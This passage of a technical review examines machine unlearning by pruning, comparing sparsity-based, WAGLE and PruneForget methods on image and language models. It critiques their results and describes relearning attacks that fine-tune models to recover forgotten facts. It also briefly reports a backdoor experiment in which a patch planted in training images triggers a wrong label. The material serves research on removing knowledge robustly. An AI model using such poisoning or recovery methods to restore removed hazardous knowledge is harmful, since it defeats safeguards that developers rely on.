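| Gradient ascent | 6.9 | 1.9 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| Fisher forgetting | 20.1 | 5.2 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 12.2 | 0.5 | 91.4 | 90.8 |

(Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, with less noise where the retain set needs precision. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set.)

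Fine-tuning improved most with pruning. It never trains on the forgotten class, so the model forgets that class only if learning the others overwrites it. A dense network probably has enough spare weights to learn the others without overwriting it, while a network with a twentieth of the weights has to reuse more of its weights. The sparse model still recognized about a quarter of the forgotten pictures, while the retrained model recognized none.

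The table doesn't include a model that was pruned but not unlearned, so we can't separate the effects of deletion and training. A backdoor experiment in the same paper does measure pruning alone. The researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and gave them a wrong label, so that the patch would later trigger that label. After pruning alone, the trigger still worked 100% of the time at every sparsity tested. Fine-tuning then weakened it, especially at 90% sparsity and above. In that experiment, pruning made the model easier to change but didn't remove what it had learned.

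The benefit is harder to see when the forget set is a random 10% of the pictures. A model retrained without them still classifies 94.6% of them correctly, because it has learned the same classes from other pictures. Fine-tuning the unpruned model gives 93.2%, already only 1.4 points from retraining. With pruning first, fine-tuning comes within 0.8 points of its retrained reference.

### A penalty instead of a deletion

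Jia and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning on the retain set with an extra penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\theta_u = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \gamma \lVert \theta \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \theta \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, while training on the retain set pushes back on the weights it needs. Weights that only the forget set used have nothing to hold them up, so they should shrink.

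With random forgetting, a penalty that began strong and faded gave a test accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.3% for a constant penalty. Its forget accuracy of 94.7% almost matched the retrained model's 94.6%, and it took 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining. However, the retrained model's test accuracy was 94.4%, so the model unlearned with the fading penalty made about one and a half times as many test errors.

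This method makes weights smaller but deletes none of them, and a small weight can still carry information.

### Un-pruning, and what a mask can reveal

When pruning comes before unlearning, the mask may depend on the forget set. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend pruning rules that depend on the forget set as little as possible. They found that iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between pruning and training on all the data, didn't help unlearning, and its unlearning scores got worse as sparsity increased. One-shot magnitude pruning did better, although it still uses weights that the forget set helped to train.

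Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, argue that people who withdraw their data are also entitled to have its influence on the pruning mask removed. They pruned one ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset and another trained without 5% of it. At 60% sparsity, the two masks overlapped by only about 58%, and they attribute the mismatch to the deleted data.

The 58% figure needs a control. If it is the share of deleted weights common to both models, the masks overlap no more than chance would produce, since two random masks that each delete 60% of the weights would share about 60% of their deletions. Chance differences between training runs might explain this better than the loss of 5% of the data. Training twice on the full dataset with different random seeds would show how much of the difference the deleted data caused.

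The un-pruning method gives the deleted weights new nonzero values and applies an ordinary unlearning method to the whole model. It then restores some of the largest previously deleted weights and repeats the process before pruning back to the original sparsity. The aim is to reach the mask that retraining without the forget set and pruning again would have produced.

The success of un-pruning depended heavily on the unlearning method it used. At 95% sparsity, the distance between the weights of the original pruned model and those of the retrained and repruned model was 21.79. Un-pruning with Fisher forgetting reduced this distance to 15.09, but four of the six unlearning methods left it between 21.54 and 21.79.

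Xiao and colleagues also found membership attacks unreliable. Slightly changing the mix of training and test pictures given to the attack could move its score anywhere between zero and one. This weakens the evidence of forgetting that many unlearning papers draw from membership scores.

### Using the forget set at every stage

PruneForget takes the opposite approach to choosing a mask and uses the forget set deliberately. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, prune whole groups of connected weights from vision models. For each group $k$, they compare how strongly the forget set and the retain set pull on its weights:

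$$S_k = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_k^{\text{forget}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert g_k^{\text{retain}} \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The gradient $g_k^{\text{forget}}$ comes from a loss that measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from uniform guessing. The gradient $g_k^{\text{retain}}$ comes from the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group with a high score matters more to the forget set.

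In PruneForget, Tai and colleagues first train the model to forget, with a penalty that shrinks high-scoring groups the most. They then prune the model, dividing each group's usual importance by its standardized score so that groups tied to the forget set are more likely to be removed. Finally, they train the smaller model to forget again while restoring its performance on the retain set. Because the method combines pruning with gradient-based unlearning, its effect can't be attributed to pruning alone.

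Tai and colleagues report a negligible gap between PruneForget and a reference model that was retrained without the forget set and then pruned. But their random-forgetting test is a poor way to judge unlearning, because a model they pruned without any attempt at unlearning also came close to the reference. When the forget set was 10% of CIFAR-10, that model had a forget accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 94.0% for the reference, and its average gap over forget, retain and test accuracy was only 0.43 points. Pruning and then applying SFRon, a gradient-based method, lowered forget accuracy to 79.1%, well below the reference.

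PruneForget was also compared with LLM-Eraser, a 2025 method that uses the forget set to choose which weights to prune from language models. LLM-Eraser transferred poorly to vision models, but this result doesn't show how well it works on language models.

### WAGLE's score

WAGLE, a 2024 paper from the group that did the sparsity work on image classifiers, studies unlearning in language models. It looks for the weights that would be most useful to train with GradDiff, NPO or PO, instead of pruning first.

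To derive the score, Jia and colleagues multiply weight $i$ by $1 + \mu$ and ask how the forget loss would change. Setting $\mu = -1$ would delete the weight. They also require the other weights to readjust so that the model still does as well as possible on the retain set. Solving that problem exactly would mean calculating how every weight's effect depends on every other weight. They simplify it by ignoring these interactions and assuming that the retain loss has the same curvature, $\gamma$, for every weight. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) For small changes, the score is then

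$$S_i \propto \theta_i\, g_i^{\text{forget}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_i^{\text{retain}}\, g_i^{\text{forget}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight and the two $g_i$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses. The first term estimates the effect of shrinking the weight on the forget loss. The second accounts for the adjustment that preserves performance on the retain set. WAGLE selects the weights with the largest absolute scores.

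The approximation holds only for small $\mu$, so the score describes the effect of changing a weight slightly. Deleting a weight could have a large effect even if its score is small.

The choice of $\gamma$ also affects which weights WAGLE selects. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues used $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million. For a weight of 0.01, the second term is larger than the first when the retain gradient exceeds $10^{-8}$. In a model with seven billion weights, a retain gradient with a norm of 0.001 would average slightly more than $10^{-8}$ per weight. So on these tests WAGLE probably ranks weights mainly by the product of the forget and retain gradients, and selects weights that matter to both sets.

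The Harry Potter test used $\gamma = 10^4$, which makes the second term tiny, so the score depends almost entirely on the forget set. WAGLE therefore uses, in effect, two quite different scoring rules on different tests.

### Does the "pruned" baseline delete anything?

After choosing a mask $m$, WAGLE trains the model by minimizing

$$\ell_f\big(m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_o\big) + \lambda\, \ell_r\big(m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_o\big),$$

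where $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the forget and retain losses and $\theta_o$ contains the original weights. A selected weight can change during training. An unselected weight keeps its original value. This is equation 8 of the paper, and deleting the unselected weights would require zeros in place of $\theta_o$.

The paper compares WAGLE with masks based on magnitude, Wanda and random choice. It calls the resulting models "pruned", which suggests deletion, but it describes training them through equation 8, and the appendices describe no separate deletion step.

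The results also favour the equation. After GradDiff with the magnitude mask, forget accuracy on TOFU was exactly the same as in the untouched model, to four decimal places. So were the accuracy and the word overlap with correct answers on questions about real authors. Deleting a substantial share of the weights would almost certainly have changed at least the wording of some answers. The random mask tells a similar story: with GradDiff and PO it gave nearly the same results as training every weight, whereas random deletion should have done visible damage. (With NPO the random mask did reduce utility considerably, but deletion should have hurt all three methods.)

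It is therefore almost certain that these baselines delete nothing.

### The results on TOFU

The TOFU experiments used a Llama-2 chat model with seven billion weights and the 10% forget set. Average efficacy combines four measures of forgetting, and average utility combines six measures of retained performance. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows the results for GradDiff.

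| Weights trained | Average efficacy | Forget accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2447 | 85.3% | 0.9037 |
| Magnitude mask | 0.2486 | 85.3% | 0.9017 |
| Wanda mask | 0.2753 | 85.5% | 0.8817 |
| Random mask | 0.4952 | 73.3% | 0.8085 |
| All | 0.5164 | 75.0% | 0.8118 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.5346 | 75.5% | 0.8127 |

The magnitude and Wanda masks prevented almost all forgetting. Wanda's slightly higher efficacy comes mostly from its membership score, since its forget accuracy didn't fall at all. Both models kept high utility because the training had barely changed them.

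WAGLE's advantage over training all the weights is also fragile. Its forget accuracy is half a point higher, which means it forgets slightly less, and the random mask has the lowest forget accuracy of the three. WAGLE has a higher average score because of "forget quality", which measures how differently the model behaves on the forget and retain sets. Without that measure, training all the weights has the higher average, 0.546 to 0.537.

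None of the four measures compares the model with one that never learned the forgotten authors, so a model can raise its average by unlearning more than it needs to match such a model. For example, NPO on all the weights had an average efficacy of 0.958 but an average utility of only 0.562. NPO and WAGLE both produced unreadable characters in a sample answer about a forgotten author, although WAGLE kept more utility overall (0.619).

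PO gave a very different result with the magnitude mask. Forget accuracy fell to 25.5%, the lowest of any mask with PO, so the magnitude mask would rank first on that measure alone. But accuracy on the retained authors also fell, to 27.0%, and average utility dropped to 0.4731, compared with 0.8894 when PO trained all the weights. The model may have learned to refuse questions about authors in general.

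This failure shows that training the weights a magnitude mask selects can change a model drastically, so the mask hadn't simply left GradDiff with too few weights to train.

### The results on WMDP

Jia and colleagues used Zephyr-7B for WMDP. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, converted from the one minus accuracy they report. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Weights trained | GradDiff: biology | GradDiff: MMLU | NPO: biology | NPO: MMLU |
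|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9 | 58.2 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Magnitude mask | 57.3 | 54.8 | 44.1 | 49.5 |
| Wanda mask | 55.1 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| All | 33.9 | 44.6 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| WAGLE mask | 32.2 | 55.3 | 30.2 | 50.3 |

WAGLE looks much better here than on TOFU. With GradDiff, it lowered the biology score slightly more than training all the weights did, and it lowered MMLU by only 2.9 points instead of 13.6. The Wanda mask was hardly selective, lowering MMLU by 7.3 points and the biology score by 8.8.

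The ranking of the two pruning masks depends on the training method. With NPO, the magnitude mask lowered biology accuracy by nearly 20 points and the Wanda mask by less than 8. So neither mask has a fixed effectiveness that researchers could cite as "the pruning baseline".

The WMDP comparison has no random mask. Its retain-loss coefficient is also four times as large in the NPO run that trains all the weights as in the other NPO runs. The larger coefficient should protect utility, so it doesn't explain why that run did so badly on MMLU, but it means the runs differ in more than the mask.

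### Why a good pruning mask can be a bad training mask

A pruning score such as Wanda's identifies the weights that matter most to general performance. If we train only those weights, almost any change that lowers performance on the forget set is likely to lower it on the retain set too. GradDiff's retain loss penalizes such changes, so the model may forget little. Weights that matter less in general might have allowed a more selective change, but the mask freezes them.

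The magnitude mask may have a more specific problem with GradDiff, because training only large weights freezes many of the weights that GradDiff would otherwise change most. In the larger TOFU pruning experiment described earlier, about three quarters of GradDiff's largest changes in the measured matrices were to the smallest 10% of weights.

Rounding could be partly responsible. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size has no effect after rounding, although it would change a much smaller weight. Jia and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, so large weights stored in bfloat16 might hardly have moved. PO did move them, but its learning rate was tuned separately and may have been higher. This explanation is a guess, and repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights would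 test it.

The Wanda mask can improve unlearning. When PO was used to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell from 0.165 to 0.074 when all the weights were trained, to 0.063 with the Wanda mask, and to 0.043 with WAGLE. But the Wanda mask lowered accuracy on general tests by about two points compared with training all the weights.

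WAGLE worked best on TOFU when it selected 80–95% of the weights for training. The mask therefore excludes a small part of the model rather than locating a small part that holds the forgotten material. It favoured the feed-forward layers and two of the four main attention matrices, and drew more heavily on the early and middle layers. Even if training works best in those layers, pruning may work better elsewhere.

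None of these runs deleted any weights, and neither mask targeted the forget set, so the weak magnitude and Wanda results are not evidence that targeted pruning fails.

### Pruning first in language models

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested gradient-based unlearning combined with real deletion of weights. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B by magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT and used the 10% forget set from TOFU. With NPO and two other unlearning methods, an aggregate score fell as sparsity increased under all three pruning rules. This is the opposite of the result for image classifiers.

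Their explanation is that pruned weights stay at zero, so the unlearning method has fewer weights to change. To remove the same amount of knowledge, it has to change each remaining weight more, which does more damage to the rest of what the model knows.

The explanation is reasonable, but a falling aggregate score isn't enough to establish it, because undirected pruning damages a language model before any unlearning begins. The experiments went up to 80% sparsity, where the damage is severe. A better test would be to take a model never trained on the forgotten authors, prune it to the same sparsity, and compare it with the pruned, unlearned model. The difference between the two would show how well unlearning worked, separately from the damage done by pruning.

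That choice of reference may explain much of the disagreement with the image results, because the image experiments compared each sparse model with a sparse retrained one. The small image classifier also tolerated more pruning than language models do. Its test accuracy stayed above 90% with 95% of its weights removed, while language models lose noticeable ability at half that sparsity.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which pruning came after unlearning. Asked about a fictional author born in Baghdad in 1934, the unlearned model gave the wrong name. After pruning, it gave the correct one, Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary. One answer is weak evidence, but it supports the two small TOFU experiments in which light pruning brought back forgotten answers. All the weights were available during unlearning, so a shortage of trainable weights can't explain the recovery.

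One proposal for improving unlearning on sparse models is to train only the surviving weights with the largest squared gradients on the forget set. The method also enlarges the updates to those weights to make up for the deleted ones. Like WAGLE, it uses the forget set to choose which weights to train, but it starts from a model that has already been pruned.

### Were the forgotten examples still recoverable?

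The WAGLE experiments didn't include a relearning test. The earlier image experiments measured accuracy, vulnerability to membership attacks and running time, but not how easily a model could recover what it had lost.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues later ran a relearning test on image classifiers, with the sparsity penalty as one baseline. Another baseline deleted a random 20% of the weights and then fine-tuned the model on the retain set. They chose unusual pictures of airplanes as the forget set because a retrained model can classify typical ones without having seen them.

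The retrained model classified about half of the unusual pictures correctly. After unlearning, many of the other models also scored around 50%, so they appeared to match it. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on only the retain set, which contains none of these pictures. Accuracy on the unusual pictures rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearning methods but stayed at 50% for the retrained model, so those unlearned models must have kept information about the pictures. This result covers a wide range of methods and doesn't by itself show that the penalty or random pruning failed.

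Models whose weights had moved further from their original values resisted relearning better. If the same holds for language models, a mask that freezes most weights could make the forgotten material easier to recover by limiting how far the weights can move.

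## Does fine-tuning bring pruned knowledge back?

Fine-tuning a pruned model on the facts it has lost will raise its accuracy on them even if pruning removed the knowledge, because the training text contains the answers. A relearning test can distinguish recovery from new learning only if it keeps some of the lost facts out of the training text and applies the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on any of them.

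### Train on some facts, test on others

Deeb and Roger randomly split the forgotten facts into a set T, which an attacker may use for fine-tuning, and a set V, which the attacker never sees. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. For example, the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain is unrelated to the year Pac-Man was released. If accuracy on V rises well above that of a never-trained model, the additional correct answers must come from the weights.

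They used five splits of 157 questions each, four for fine-tuning and one for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method couldn't pass just by disabling one format. They fine-tuned for up to six epochs at six learning rates and kept the best result on V. Choosing the best of many runs inflates the score slightly, so the never-trained model should be fine-tuned and scored the same way.

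Suppose a model answers 64% of the questions correctly before pruning and 30% afterwards. After fine-tuning on T, the pruned model gets 55% of the held-out questions right, while a model that never knew the facts gets 32% after the same fine-tuning. The share of the lost knowledge that came back is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{55 - 32}{64 - 32} \approx 72\%.$$

The formula uses the never-trained model's 32% as its baseline, not the pruned model's 30%, which measures how much the model seemed to forget. This is because some of the rise from 30% to 55% may come from getting used to the question format or picking up general patterns in T. If the never-trained model had reached 45%, the recovery would be only 53%, even with the same scores for the pruned model.

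Pruning can affect both ends of this scale. A pruned model may learn more slowly than an unpruned one, so the never-trained model should have the same share of its weights removed. Pruning may also prevent the model from reaching 64%. If the fine-tuned pruned model scores only 58% on similar facts that nobody tried to remove, 58% is a fairer ceiling, and the recovery becomes $(55-32)/(58-32) \approx 88\%$.

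The estimate is also noisy. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error on an accuracy, measured over two splits, at no more than about 5.5 points. If the 55% accuracy alone were off by that much in either direction, the recovery could be as low as 55% or as high as 89%.

A method that hardly unlearned anything can look robust to fine-tuning because there is little to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have nearly the same forget accuracy and have done similar damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

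### What the test found for other methods

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods other than pruning (GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts from pretraining included dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, fine-tuning restored the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning.

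That 88% is a ratio of two accuracies and doesn't subtract the accuracy of a model that never knew the facts. In the worked example, the same ratio would be 55/64, or 86%, instead of 72%, and a model with none of the facts left in its weights would still get 50%. Nobody has a version of Llama that never read these facts, so we can't correct the published figure exactly. With the example's accuracies, a ratio of 88% would mean a recovery of about 76%.

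Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Fine-tuning still brought accuracy on the dates back to a high level. A pruned model that fails every test could likewise still hold the facts.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU's recovery was still high, but the plain ratio for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after fine-tuning on T. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a ratio of 35% corresponds to a recovery of only about 6%. So these methods may have removed most of the birthdays, or at least prevented this attack from recovering them.

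The birthday data also shows that a small data error can change the result of such a test. An early version accidentally gave a few names two different birth years, and on that version fine-tuning recovered the birthdays after every unlearning method. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to remain in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Fine-tuning on T quickly raised accuracy on the held-out unlearned birthdays to 83%, so essentially all of the hidden knowledge came back.

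The test can miss knowledge that pruning has only hidden. Gradient-based unlearning may train a model to suppress a whole kind of fact, and training on T then undoes the suppression for V as well. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place. Pruning doesn't train the model to suppress anything, and if it has cut a different connection for each fact, repairing the connections for T leaves those for V broken, even if the weights still hold most of the information. High recovery would therefore be strong evidence that pruning had only hidden the knowledge, but low recovery would be weaker evidence of removal than it is for a method such as RMU.

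The test also doesn't work for skills like coding, which don't divide into independent facts. Testing the models that lost their coding ability through selective neuron pruning would require comparing how fast they and a never-trained model learn to code.

### Can a deleted weight grow back?

Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, or by an amount based on it. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

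$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_i(t)\, x_j(t),$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $x_j(t)$ is the input on token $t$ and $\delta_i(t)$ measures how the loss responds to the output. The weight itself isn't in the formula. A weight of zero therefore usually receives a gradient like any other and starts to grow again at the first training step.

A frozen mask prevents pruned weights from regrowing during fine-tuning by resetting them to zero after each step. Developers who prune for speed use one to keep the model sparse. An attacker who has downloaded the model has no reason to use one, so a security test should let the weights regrow. A test with a frozen mask instead shows whether the surviving weights can produce the forgotten answers by themselves.

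Whole neurons behave differently. A simple neuron computes $h = \phi(w \cdot x + b)$ from its inputs and adds $v h$ to the layer's output, where $w$ holds the incoming weights, $b$ is the bias, $v$ holds the outgoing weights and $\phi$ is the activation function. For a single token, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \delta\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (\delta \cdot v)\,\phi'(w \cdot x + b)\, x,$$

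and the gradient of $b$ is the same as that of $w$ without the final $x$. If pruning sets $w$, $b$ and $v$ all to zero, then $h = \phi(0)$, which is zero for the usual activation functions (ReLU, GELU and SiLU). The gradient of $v$ is zero because $h$ is zero, and the gradients of $w$ and $b$ are zero because $v$ is zero. The neuron stays dead however long the training lasts, and any recovery has to use other neurons.

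Whether fine-tuning brings pruned knowledge back depends heavily on which weights the pruning rule deletes. Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have no bias and multiply two weighted sums, $h = \phi(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$.

| Weights set to zero | Simple neuron with GELU | Gated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | outgoing weights can regrow | outgoing weights can regrow |
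| Incoming only (and bias) | incoming weights can regrow | neuron stays dead |
| Both | neuron stays dead | neuron stays dead |

The first row applies to pruning weights ranked by the ratio of input norms. In the second feed-forward matrix, this pruning deletes only a neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron still activates on the forgotten material, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it.

Setting a dead neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to small random values can revive it, because this makes the gradients nonzero again. Xiao and colleagues assign random values to deleted weights in one version of their un-pruning method.

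Even if fine-tuning is allowed to change pruned weights, they may not return to their original size. AdamW, a common training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundred steps would bring a pruned weight from zero to about 0.001 at most, while weights in language models are often around 0.02. Short fine-tuning can therefore bring back knowledge only through small, coordinated changes to many weights, some of which may be pruned ones.

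### Half the neurons of a small model

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, followed a concept inside a model as it relearned after neuron pruning. They used DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, with 66 and 82 million weights, and GPT-2. (They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but their results list 12 layers, which fits the smallest version, with about 124 million.)

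They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs on named entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organizations in a sentence. The training data was about 15,000 labeled English news sentences. To find the neurons most involved with place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words. They then deleted the half of each model's neurons with the largest differences and retrained the model on the same task.

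Their main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked entities that are correct with the share of true entities the model finds. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
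| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's performance dropped and recovered sharply, but the pruning was hardly specific to place names. In one run, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 on place names and from 0.936 to 0.028 on all entities. When Lo and colleagues deleted the neurons for person names instead, overall F1 fell similarly, from 0.938 to 0.037, and returned to 0.905 after two epochs.

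The random control was run only on DistilGPT2, so it has to be compared with the middle column. Deleting random neurons did much more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, and two epochs of retraining repaired only half of the damage from random deletion. Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that the fast recovery is particular to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that random deletion damaged the early layers more. The place-name neurons were most common in the last layer and almost absent from the first, on which all later layers depend.

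### Where the concept went

Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%, the highest of any layer. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5. In GPT-2, these neurons became more evenly spread across the layers.

Some of this shift follows from the method. Pruning had removed the top half of the old ranking, which was weighted towards the late layers, so the top neurons in the new ranking had to come from those that were left.

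The starting figures for random and targeted pruning disagree, although both start from the same kind of model. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilGPT2 has 25.8% of the most responsive neurons in the targeted pruning results but only 7.0% in the random pruning results. After retraining, the figures are 7.8% and 28.3%. One possible explanation is that the before and after columns for random pruning were swapped. If so, every layer's share after random pruning and retraining is within one percentage point of its share after targeted pruning and retraining, and the concept's move to earlier layers did not depend on which neurons Lo and colleagues deleted.

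Lo and colleagues also examined individual neurons, including one in layer 5 of DistilBERT that originally responded most strongly to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch "Bronze" was back among them, so the neuron responded to words related to places as well as some of its original words. Neurons that relearned the concept tended to have responded to similar words before pruning, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose.

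### Did the model remember or learn again?

The retraining data contained the labels for the task the model had lost, so DistilBERT's quick return to 0.915 doesn't show that any knowledge of the task survived. The original model took only three epochs on the same sentences to reach 0.937. With batches of eight sentences, two epochs are about 3,750 steps, which is plenty of training for a task this size.

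The experiment lacks a control, which would be a DistilBERT pretrained but not trained on entity recognition, pruned in the same way and then trained for two epochs. If this control reached an F1 of 0.90, the recovery would be $(0.915-0.90)/(0.937-0.90)$, or about 41%. If it reached 0.915, the recovery would be zero. The estimate depends on a few hundredths of F1, so this task is poorly suited to separating recovery from learning.

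After eight epochs of fine-tuning, DistilGPT2 without its place-name neurons scored 0.507, well above the 0.434 it had before pruning. The original model evidently hadn't finished learning the task, and the pruned one learned something new during the extra epochs. Training an unpruned copy for the same eight epochs would have shown how much the extra training added.

Lo and colleagues don't state whether they kept the deleted weights at zero during retraining. Their learning rate of 0.00002 over thousands of steps would let a deleted weight regrow to several hundredths, so the pruned neurons may have helped the model recover. The experiment still shows that half of a small model's neurons are enough for this task, and that a model can handle a concept again after the neurons most active on it are deleted.

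### Relearning from unrelated text

A harder test of removal is to fine-tune the model on text that contains none of the forgotten material. If the forgotten answers return, the model can't have learned them from that text. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (ICML 2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared equal amounts of three kinds of text: the forget set, similar text from the retain set, and unrelated text. All three restored performance, the forget set fastest. In most experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough.

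The experiments mainly covered gradient-based methods on Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, with paper abstracts, code and mathematics as the material to forget. Some of the most useful results come from applying gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive deletion requests, then fine-tuning the model on all the forgotten material. Before any unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

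| Learning rate of the unlearning | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The retain-set columns are better evidence than the forget-set columns, which are harder to interpret because the model had just trained on the forget-set text. The relearning text contained no retain-set material, yet retain-set accuracy recovered almost completely in the first two rows. The unlearning must therefore have disrupted the model's general ability without destroying it.

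Three unlearned models all looked ruined, but after fine-tuning, two of them worked again and the third didn't. Xu and colleagues found that they could often tell beforehand which models would recover by measuring how far the hidden states had drifted from those of the original model. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the average drift on the forget set was 11.5 before relearning and 1.4 afterwards, while at 0.00003 it was above 100 both times. Among pruned models with near-zero scores, the same measurement could help to distinguish those that can be repaired from those that can't.

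They also describe one case as seemingly irreversible. It combined GradDiff with WAGLE, which uses a mask to choose which weights to train and deletes none. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a stronger version, it fell to 27.8% and rose to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated text. Accuracy on the retain set had also dropped, by 9.6 points in one version and 14.1 in the other.

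These runs used only the two slower kinds of relearning text. Xu and colleagues don't compare them with GradDiff alone under the same conditions, so we can't attribute the difference to the mask. The result shows that a weak attack failed, but fine-tuning on a small piece of the forget set might have succeeded.

Other researchers use similar attacks. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) fine-tunes unlearned models on Wikipedia text and on WMDP's forget sets. In *BLADE* (2026), one epoch of fine-tuning on TOFU's forget set weakened both the paper's own unlearning method and a recent competing one.

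### Relearning tests on pruned language models

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pruning. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning, ranks individual weights by their relative importance to the forget and retain sets, and they used it to set 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero. They also tested Pochinkov and Schoots's neuron pruning method, pruning 5% of the feed-forward neurons.

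The relearning attack fine-tuned the released model for one epoch with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, on the retain set, on the forget set and on both together. This was ordinary fine-tuning, so the deleted weights were presumably free to regrow, but they had little chance to regrow far. Zeroing a weight moves it by its own size, so the reported distance between the original and pruned models implies that a typical deleted weight was about 0.023. With batches of 32, an epoch on 3,600 retained pairs takes about 113 steps, enough for such a weight to regrow to roughly a twentieth of its original size.

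Chen and colleagues measured forgetting by extraction strength. They gave the model more and more of the correct answer until it could produce the rest exactly. The score is one minus the share of the answer the model needed, so a high score means it can produce most of the answer itself. The table shows averages over TOFU's three forget sets for Llama-3.2-1B. In the last column, higher is better.

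| | Before the attack | After training on the retain set | After training on both sets | Utility before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Neuron pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, more protective | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
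| Forget-Retain Pruning, less protective | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The first row shows the never-trained model, a control that Lo and colleagues lacked. Training on both sets, which include the forgotten answers, raised its score only from 0.064 to 0.071. One epoch at this learning rate is too little to teach the facts afresh, so any larger rise should come mostly from what was left in the weights. By that standard, neither pruning method fully removed the knowledge. Models pruned with either method also improved when trained only on the retained authors.

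How much came back? Chen and colleagues don't list the extraction strength of the original model, but it was probably at least the 0.742 that the RMU model regained. With that as the ceiling, the attack on both sets left neuron pruning with at most

$$\frac{0.237 - 0.071}{0.742 - 0.071} \approx 25\%$$

of the knowledge. The figure is 19% for the more protective version of their own rule, 5% for the less protective one and 39% for NPO. Some of this had never gone away, since most of these models were already above 0.064 before the attack.

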